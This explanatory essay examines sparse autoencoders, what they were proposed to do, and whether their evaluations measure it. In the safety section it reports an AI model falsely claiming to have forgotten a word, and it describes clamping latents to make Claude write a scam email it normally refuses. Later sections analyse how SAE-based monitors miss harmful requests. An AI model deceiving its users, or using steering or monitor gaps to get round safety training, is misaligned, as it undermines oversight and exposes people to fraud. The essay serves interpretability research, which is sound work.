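# What sparse autoencoders are for, and whether their evaluations measure it

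## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is construct validity?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity from a long list of parts, using only a few at a time, and researchers hope that each part will correspond to something a person can recognise. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by analysing its internal components. Researchers have proposed using SAEs to explain, steer and monitor models, among other uses. SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the correct parts to check against.

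### Activations, mixed neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron, and the obvious way to understand such a layer would be to note which inputs each neuron responds to.

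That often doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that one is active tells you very little about what the network is doing.

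The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set it out and tested it on very small networks. Suppose a model represents many features, meaning properties of its input such as "this text is in Arabic script", and each feature has its own direction in activation space. The activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can store more features than it has neurons. However, the features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, several others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are rare, because two of them are seldom active together,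 and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small amounts of noise.

Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, at oblique angles. A purely linear version of the network never did this, however rare the features were.

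Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but some of it seems to. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that actual language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model of this kind. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes a different part of the picture. It argues that models do not push important features towards right angles at all, and that the angles between related features encode how those features are related. The evidence covers a fairly small set of features with human ratings, but if the finding holds more widely, some of the apparent interference between features is information about how they are related.

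Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though the network is not storing more features than it has neurons.

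The word "feature" is also used loosely. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define, considered three working definitions, and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron. Under this definition, what counts as a feature depends on how networks develop. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) instead treats a feature's value as depending only on the input text, so features can exist without any language model.

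### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the superposition picture is roughly right, the task is to recover a long list of feature strengths from a short, dense activation. Infinitely many lists fit the same activation, so recovery depends on assuming that almost every entry is zero. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that could handle billions of examples. They also chose it because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself has no means of reading, a reason that bears on what the method is for.

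Let *x* be an activation with *n* numbers in it. The SAE has *m* units, called latents, and *m* is usually much larger than *n*. It works in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. $W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each latent, $b_e$ is a list of *m* learned offsets, and $b_d$ is a list of *n* learned offsets that the SAE subtracts on the way in and adds back on the way out. ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result, *f*, holds one strength for each latent. The second line is the decoder. $W_d$ is a table whose columns are the directions of the latents, each of length 1. The decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary. (Bricken and colleagues, like many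 others, call the latents themselves "features", which rather assumes the answer to the question of whether they match anything in the model.)

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1\Big)$$

*X* is the set of training activations and |*X*| is how many there are. The first term inside the brackets is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' strengths and λ is a number the researcher picks in advance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

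Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active at once, low. But L0 changes in discrete steps, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly, and researchers use the sum of the latents' strengths as a proxy. Some later designs don't need the proxy. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the *k* strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an SAE has three latents with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), $b_d$ is zero, and the input activation is (0.6,0.8). The third latent can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own at strength 1, for an L0 of 1 and a summed strength of 1. The first two latents can also reconstruct it exactly, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for an L0 of 2 and a summed strength of 1.4. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is λ for the single latent and 1.4λ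 for the pair, so the single latent gives the lower loss. This only works because every direction has length 1. If the third direction could grow to (6,8), a strength of 0.1 would give the same reconstruction, and training could lower the penalty by lengthening directions instead of using fewer latents.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. With λ at 0.2, lowering the third latent from 1 to 0.9 raises the error from 0 to 0.01 but cuts the penalty from 0.20 to 0.18. The total falls from 0.20 to 0.19, so the slightly wrong reconstruction scores better than the perfect one.

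The encoder has to compute the sparse description in one pass. If its weights copied the three directions, the strengths would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all three latents would fire, and the rebuilt activation would be (1.2,1.6), twice too large. With weights of (1,−0.75), (−4/3,1) and (2.5,2.5), and an offset of −2.5 on the third latent, only the third latent fires, with strength 1, as it should. These weights also give the right answer when the input is (1,0) or (0,1) alone. Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained SAEs, where latents with similar directions have encoder weights that point further apart than the directions do, which helps keep one latent from firing on another's direction.

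The sparser description may not be the better one. Suppose the model uses (1,0) for "in French" and (0,1) for "about law", and represents a French contract by using both. The third latent, which a person might well label "French law", is then a handy summary of a common kind of text, but it doesn't match any feature in the model. If the model did have a separate feature for French law, every number in the example would be the same, so we can't use those numbers to distinguish the two cases.

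No term in the loss measures whether the SAE helps anyone explain the model or change its behaviour, or what the rest of the model does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore learn patterns in the text that have no bearing on how the network works. Because the loss leaves out effects on the model's output, they could use those effects as a separate check. One of their latents seemed to respond to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they removed that latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is decent evidence about one latent, from a handful chosen because they were easy to test.

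Bricken and colleagues had nothing comparable for the dictionary as a whole. They write that they spent quite some time looking for a single number to guide their work, as test loss guides most machine learning, but had not yet found a satisfactory one. One candidate, based on information theory, generally did not match how interpretable the latents looked to them. They instead used a mix of manual inspection, reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models whose features they already knew.

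### Measuring what nobody can see

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. Nobody can observe a pupil's mathematical ability directly, so a school sets a test and infers the ability from the score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to justify that inference. The ability is a construct, a postulated attribute assumed to show in test performance. Operationalisation means turning the construct into a procedure that yields a number, such as counting a pupil's correct answers to forty word problems. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

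A school that only wanted to predict next year's exam results would just need to compute how well the test scores predict them. The claim that the test *measures mathematical ability* is harder to support, because the same correlation might have another explanation and there is no agreed measure of ability to compare the test against.

Reliability is the easier property to establish. A test is reliable if pupils who sit it again a week later get much the same marks. But if the problems are written in long, tangled sentences, slow readers will lose marks both times, and the test will reliably measure reading as well as mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl mention such a case, in which pupils' mistakes on a mathematics test often come from misreading the question, so a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics.

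*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives two checks that can catch this. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of one construct. For example, the written test should agree with a teacher's oral examination in mathematics. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not correlate too strongly. The written test fails this check if its scores correlate with reading scores as closely as they do with the oral examination. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on a single scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones.

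Their review of older data shows how badly this can go. In a study of schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the two ratings (.82 and .80). Yet the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The classmates were consistent, but much of what they were consistent about seems to have come from the method of rating and had little to do with courtesy in particular. (The word-association test deserves some of the blame, since its own reliability for courtesy was a feeble .28.)

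Construct validation can begin before the construct is fully defined. Cronbach and Meehl use temperature as their example. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others, then found that a column of mercury roughly matched what they felt. They came to trust the mercury over touch because it fitted so many other regularities. Cronbach and Meehl do require that a construct belong to some network of testable relations, and that the people using a test accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

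AI researchers have started to use this vocabulary for their own tests. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found recurring patterns in tasks and scoring that undermine the claims people make from the results. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account over two later alternatives.

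This vocabulary fits SAEs fairly well. Reconstruction error and L0 are easy to compute, and researchers can check how much any other score changes when they run the same test twice on the same SAE. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that even an arbitrary function of the latents would pass this check if it were repeatable. Validity requires a construct, and Chanin's is the quality of an SAE: the degree to which its latents' directions align with semantically meaningful features. Nobody knows what those features are in a real language model, so Chanin also tests the scores on synthetic data with features planted in advance. In that setting, quality means matching the planted features, which doesn't involve a human reader.

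Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers use many scores without defining the notion of quality those scores are collectively meant to measure. They propose that an SAE should provide a set of units in which explanations make sense to people. This requires that few latents be active at once because, they argue, nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is meaningful by itself. An SAE that recovered every planted feature in Chanin's synthetic data could still fail that requirement if enough features were active together. The two proposals differ roughly as the two psychologists did over aggressiveness, and an engineer who only wants to steer a model might accept neither as the construct an SAE score should measure.

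## What were sparse autoencoders said to be for?

The researchers who first trained SAEs on language models didn't settle on a single purpose either. Four early publications, which appeared between December 2022 and May 2024, contain most of their hopes, and these fall into six groups:

- Feature recovery: finding the directions that the model itself uses.
- Explanation: describing what the model is doing in terms a person can understand.
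- Steering: changing the model's output by altering its activations.
- Monitoring: reading the activations to detect a specified condition while the model runs.
- Circuit discovery: finding the components and connections that together produce a behaviour.
- Discovery of unknown concepts: finding things in the model that nobody had thought to look for.

Nobody sorted the hopes this way at the time, and the researchers often treated several of them as consequences of one success.

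### Recovering the model's features

The earliest of the four publications, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, is mainly about feature recovery. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who wrote it at the AI company Conjecture, wanted to know whether an SAE would find features that they had planted themselves. They picked random directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and built artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time. To imitate a real model, they made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together. They then trained an SAE on the artificial activations and compared its dictionary with the planted directions, using a score called mean max cosine similarity:

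$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{d \in D}\;\cos(g,d)$$

*G* is the set of planted directions and *D* is the dictionary. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The score is the average similarity between each planted feature and its most similar latent.

With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the planted features almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the team at Conjecture, who had thought an SAE might find directions that reconstruct the activations well but have little to do with the planted ones. That did happen when the penalty was too low, so they warned, at the start of this line of work, that a low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

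Their own score has gaps too. Take the earlier example in which the model uses (1,0) for "in French" and (0,1) for "about law". An SAE with both of these latents and a third for "French law", at (0.6,0.8), would score a perfect 1, because the formula ignores any latent that isn't the best match for something. An SAE that had "in French" and "French law" but had missed "about law" would still score 0.9. (In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a high score is much harder to get by luck.)

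Nobody can compute this score for a real language model, so the Conjecture team looked for indirect signs of success, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. This uses reliability as evidence of validity, and has the same weakness as the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty. Two SAEs trained with the same loss can make the same mistake. For example, a "French law" latent might lower the loss in both.

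The dictionaries the team trained on a small six-layer language model often didn't agree. The other signs also differed from those in the artificial data. For example, some latents in the artificial data stopped firing once a dictionary was too large, but this never happened with the language model, even in the largest dictionaries. The team suggested several reasons, including insufficient training and the possibility that real models have no consistent set of true features. One of them later wrote that he strongly suspected insufficient training, but also that SAEs probably don't learn the features that matter most to how the network functions.

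In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) kept the goal of recovery and stated it formally as a requirement that, for every feature of the network, the dictionary contain a direction approximately equal to it. They couldn't test this on the models they studied, and one of their results counts against it. As they increased the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction got steadily worse, with no sudden drop in quality. If each activation had one correct sparse description, we might expect a sudden drop once the SAE used fewer latents than that description needs. Cunningham and colleagues took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though they thought many more experiments were needed to confirm this.

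Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they had evidence that latents are more than an accident of one training run. They trained SAEs on two language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and matched each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between the matched latents' activity was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They also trained an SAE on a model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's latents fired on just one token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others, so the interpretable latents in the trained model don't come from the text alone.

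However, the number of latents for a given subject depended on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. They suspected that the model has an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary covers more coarsely. But they also considered versions of the theory in which there may be no correct number of features.

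### Explaining the model to people

Researchers can check whether people understand the latents, even if nobody can check whether the latents match the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an automated procedure developed at OpenAI. They showed GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated a latent and asked it to describe what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

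On average, the latents scored higher than random directions, the model's own coordinates and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers but almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues also listed the scores of the first five latents in one dictionary, which ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring latent, according to its description, responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. It seems rather like the polysemantic neurons that researchers wanted to avoid. A description can predict a latent's activity well even when the latent responds to a mixture of things.

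Bricken and colleagues wanted more than a good description of the inputs. In their view, a sparse decomposition is useful for interpreting a network if it meets three conditions:

1. People can describe which inputs activate each latent, and the description makes sense on a diverse set of texts.
2. People can describe how each latent affects the later layers, and this is consistent with the description of its inputs.
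3. The latents explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

A latent could meet all of these conditions without matching any feature of the model, so Bricken and colleagues could use the conditions without taking a position on whether features are real.

They tested whether a latent's inputs agree with its effects by giving a language model a description of what activates the latent and asking which tokens the latent would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

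Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the latents explained by replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Their main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%. These figures include the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret, so they don't measure how much of the layer a person could understand. Bricken and colleagues called this the question they were least able to answer.

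Their judgements about individual latents were also provisional. Some latents that made no sense at first became understandable after closer inspection, so a latent that looks meaningless may only need more study. They wrote that without a satisfactory metric, they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from Bricken's one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, where both teams worked. The paper's largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss to choose its settings, but described the loss as only a proxy for what they cared about, "interpretable features that explain model behavior". A latent has to meet both conditions, since it might be easy to interpret and still explain little of what the model does.

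Templeton and colleagues found that a different sparsity penalty improved their proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, and they didn't know why. They also wrote that it wasn't clear what the true objective should be, or how to tell whether they had balanced reconstruction and sparsity well. In an abstract that accompanies a later copy of the paper, they add that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

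### Six uses from one decomposition

Bricken and colleagues also listed six things that a decomposition meeting their three conditions would allow researchers to do. They could:

1. work out what a latent contributes to the layer's output on a particular example;
2. monitor the network for a particular latent;
3. change the network's behaviour predictably by changing the strengths of some latents;
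4. show that the network has learned a certain property of its data;
5. show that it is using that property on a particular example; and
6. design inputs that activate a chosen latent and elicit certain outputs.

The list includes monitoring and steering, and most of the other items are kinds of explanation. It doesn't include circuit discovery, although Bricken and colleagues thought a good decomposition would give researchers a starting point for that too.

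Cunningham and colleagues presented SAEs as a way to resolve superposition, and suggested that this could make it easier to map circuits, edit models and understand their representations. This was reasonable, because if superposition is the main obstacle to understanding and editing models, a method that resolves it should help with both.

But the three conditions don't guarantee that a latent will suit every use on the list. Bricken and colleagues' main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic latent fired instead. These misses hardly matter for explanation, because the latent still responds to Arabic script and a person can learn about the exceptions. But an engineer who used it to detect Arabic text would miss some.

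Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the activity of their Arabic-script latent and an automatic test for the script, which they considered substantial. They examined specificity (whether the script is present when the latent fires) more carefully than sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the script is present), because specificity matters more for ruling out polysemantic latents. That priority made sense for finding units with a single meaning, but a monitor for dangerous behaviour needs sensitivity at least as much as specificity.

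Sensitivity was harder to measure for abstract concepts. A program can recognise Arabic script by its characters, but no comparable rule identifies every discussion of neuroscience. Templeton and colleagues introduced their results with four latents, for which they tried to show only that the concept was present when the latent fired and that changing the latent's strength had a relevant effect on the output.

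### Safety

Cunningham and colleagues had mentioned AI deception as one reason to study the inside of models. Templeton and colleagues went further and looked for latents connected with ways a model might cause harm. They found some for security flaws in code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, among other things.

Most of their evidence that these latents affect behaviour comes from steering. They "clamped" latents, holding each at a chosen strength, often several times the highest value they had seen it reach. With a latent for unsafe code clamped at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a short program that reserved one byte too little memory and never released it. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but with a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000. These examples show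 fairly clearly that the latents influence the output, but at such extreme strengths they are weak evidence of what the latents do in ordinary use. They also show that steering can undo safety training as well as reinforce it.

Templeton and colleagues presented less evidence for monitoring. They hoped that researchers might one day reliably know whether a model was lying, and described detecting deception as an important use of the method. In their case study, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind can't forget a word on request while it is still in the input. They looked at the latents active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty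 had a similar effect.

This is a striking example of steering, but only weak evidence that latents are useful for monitoring. Templeton and colleagues already knew the answer was false when they searched for a relevant latent. They didn't test whether the same latent would detect other lies, and it also activates on ordinary stories about people who are unsure what to do.

They themselves warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that we can't tell from a latent related to deception which of them applies. They wrote that their work didn't show that any of the latents were *actually* useful for safety, only that many seemed *plausibly* useful.

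In the longer term, they hoped interpretability would serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will stay safe once people use it. This would work only if the latents kept their meaning on unfamiliar inputs. They were encouraged that latents from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images, such as pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, but they called these observations very preliminary.

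### Circuits and unknown concepts

Cunningham and colleagues offered the most direct evidence on circuits. They used a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. They ran the model on the sentence with Bob replaced by another name, such as Vanessa, and recorded the strengths of the latents. Then they ran it on the original sentence, replaced some of the latents' strengths with the recorded ones, and measured how close the output came to that for the altered sentence.

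Getting the output equally close to the target took changes to fewer sparse autoencoder latents than principal components, which are directions found by a standard statistical method. The changes to the activations were also smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, so sparsity seems to be responsible. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how close the output could get. The comparison covered one task that other researchers had studied, with 50 test examples.

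This experiment identifies the latents that matter for a behaviour, but it doesn't show how they are connected. To trace the connections, Cunningham and colleagues worked through one example of their choosing, a latent in the last layer that predicts a closing bracket. They removed latents in the previous layer one at a time, ranked them by how much each removal weakened the chosen latent, and then repeated the process for earlier layers. The result was a tree of latents, many of which could be interpreted as contexts that come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms.

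SAEs might also reveal things that researchers didn't know to look for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but they couldn't see at first what the third responded to. They then noticed that it activated strongly on "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces encoded in base64. They decoded the passages that activated each latent most strongly and found readable text only in those for the third. They hadn't expected a one-layer model to distinguish base64 that encodes ordinary text from base64 that doesn't, and they could check this interpretation because base64 can be decoded.

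Templeton and colleagues made this one of their main arguments for SAEs over linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. Somebody has to choose the concept before training a probe, and they said they might not have predicted that a latent for internal conflict would matter when Claude claimed to forget a word. They also cited earlier work on a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that the model represented pieces as black or white, but it actually represented them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Templeton and colleagues argued that an SAE wouldn't have made this assumption. That may be true, but other researchers corrected the mistake without an SAE, so the case shows the danger of guessing the concept in advance but is little evidence of how well SAEs avoid it.

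The other argument was that training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but researchers only have to do it once, and afterwards they can often find a relevant latent with one or a few prompts. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built alternative directions from the same handful of examples they used to find latents. They couldn't interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They acknowledged that the alternatives might do better with more data and that the practical advantage of SAEs remained to be seen.

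### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious hope was to guarantee that a model won't do dangerous things, such as deceive people, by explaining its computations in terms of a complete list of its features. Cunningham and colleagues, who credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models, call this enumerative safety. They describe it as a dream and hope that SAEs are a step towards it.

Such a guarantee requires far more of an SAE than any of the other uses. One good latent can show that a model represents deception, but a guarantee has to rule things out, which requires a complete list of features and correct descriptions of them. Researchers would also need to know how the features interact, because features that look harmless might produce deception together. Templeton and colleagues expected to find features for deception in any model trained on many stories about people betraying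 each other, so researchers could not simply check that the list contains none. They would have to show that the model never uses those features to deceive anyone.

The early SAEs were far from complete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly like going from choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 40. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. They had no estimate of the total and weren't sure that a total was the right way to think about it. Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be no correct number of features, in which case it isn't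 clear what a complete list would be.

By 2024 some researchers were also planning to translate whole networks into SAE latents and the connections between them. They wanted the resulting description to be as accurate and as short as possible, which is a different standard from matching the model's own features. Sceptics replied that a full account of a ten-terabyte model might take up about ten terabytes. Supporters expected AI systems to do much of the reading, and thought the accuracy people needed would depend on the use. To audit a model for deception, for instance, people might only have to find the circuits involved and detect when those were active, which could mean explaining a tiny fraction of the network.

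## Would success at one purpose bring success at the others?

Bricken and colleagues expected one good decomposition to allow six different uses. That is plausible if all the uses need the same things from an SAE. We can check this by working out what each use requires and seeing whether latents that meet one requirement tend to meet the others.

### What each purpose requires

A person who wants to explain what the model is doing on some text reads the labels of the active latents. The explanation will be wrong if the labels are wrong, and incomplete if the labelled latents make up only a small part of the activation. It does less harm if a latent occasionally misses text it should fire on, as the latent for Arabic script does.

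A monitor for harmful requests needs only one good latent, and it wouldn't matter if nobody could interpret the other million. But that latent has to fire on nearly every harmful request, including kinds that nobody thought of when choosing it.

Steering depends little on when a latent fires, because the engineer sets the latent's strength by hand. Adjusting that strength has to change the output as intended without affecting anything else.

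Circuit discovery depends on the whole dictionary. If a second training run gave different latents, researchers would draw a different diagram of the same behaviour. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the diagram, even though the model uses it.

| Purpose | What a latent must do | What the dictionary must do | What does little harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature recovery | Match one feature in direction and in when it fires | Contain every feature | Latents that nobody can label |
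| Explanation | Fit its label wherever it fires | Account for most of the activation, with few latents active at once | Occasional misses |
| Monitoring | Fire on nearly every case, also on new kinds of input, with few enough false alarms | Contain a latent for the condition | Gaps everywhere else |
| Steering | Change the output as intended, without side effects | Contain a latent for the behaviour | Firing at odd times |
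| Circuit discovery | Stay the same from one training run to the next | Leave little of the activation unexplained | Odd latents that play no part in the behaviour |
| Discovery of unknown concepts | Make sense to someone who wasn't looking for it | Include concepts that nobody listed in advance | Poor detection, if researchers can follow up by other means |

### A good label and a poor monitor

An invented example shows how an SAE can succeed at one of two purposes, explanation and monitoring, but fail at the other. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and an engineer can detect them with either an SAE latent or a linear probe. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

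| Detector | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 40 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| Probe | 95 | 50 | 66% | 95% |

"Harmful requests" is a good label for this latent, since it fits 40 of the 42 prompts on which the latent fires. The label would probably also score well on Cunningham and colleagues' automated test, because that test used only five random passages for each label. Here, a random prompt has a 0.6% chance of being one of the 60 harmful prompts that the latent misses, so five random prompts would include none of them about 97% of the time.

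Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem either. The latent and the probe make a similar number of errors, 62 and 55, but 60 of the latent's errors are harmful prompts that it fails to flag.

The latent's one advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. If harmful prompts were a hundred times rarer and both detectors kept the same error rates, a million prompts would again include 100 harmful ones. The probe would still catch 95 of them but would raise about 5,050 false alarms, compared with about 200 for the latent. A company that had to review every alarm by hand might then prefer the latent, if it could accept missing 60% of the harmful prompts.

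### Feature absorption

Real latents miss cases that their labels cover, partly because of the training loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent represents the general feature in its place.

They first produced it in artificial data with four features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. Then they made one feature, B, occur only when another, A, was present, just as the word "short" occurs only with the property "starts with S". The latent for A stopped firing whenever B was present, and the latent for B took on a direction that combined A and B.

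This lowers the loss for the same reason that the "French law" latent did, because one active latent adds less to the loss than two. The SAE has to keep separate latents for French and law alongside the "French law" latent, since some French texts aren't about law and some legal texts aren't in French. But B never occurs without A, so the SAE doesn't need to keep a pure latent for B.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. They chose the first letter of a word as the concept because the right answer is always known. In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" detected these words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is at most 1). But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction was only about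 a fifth as similar as the first's to the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

The model used that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the SAE had captured the information, but anyone watching the latent labelled "starts with S" would have missed it.

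They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs. No SAE matched the linear probes at detecting first letters. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, like the one in the invented example, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. Their count of absorption is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent fires in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes many cases in which the main latent still fires weakly.

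This is strong evidence about spelling, but less direct evidence about anything a company would want to monitor. Still, the same mechanism could operate wherever a specific concept implies a general one. A request for malware is a harmful request, so a "harmful requests" latent might fail to activate on the prompts that activate a "malware" latent. An engineer who knew this could watch both latents. But the engineer would need labelled examples of harmful requests to find out which other latents to watch, and could use the same examples to train a probe.

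Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses across a much wider range of latents. They showed a language model texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not explain these misses. Human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents with the original examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for new texts that did activate the latent.

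Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but they count 82 of 1,347, or about 6%, and most latents did well. However, they had to leave out rare latents and those that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which removed nearly four-fifths of the latents in their largest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million.

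Their test is also easier than a monitor's job, because it uses only texts that resemble the latent's own examples. A latent that fired on every request for a weapon and on no other harmful request could get a perfect score, but as a monitor it would miss every scam.

### Names from the strongest activations

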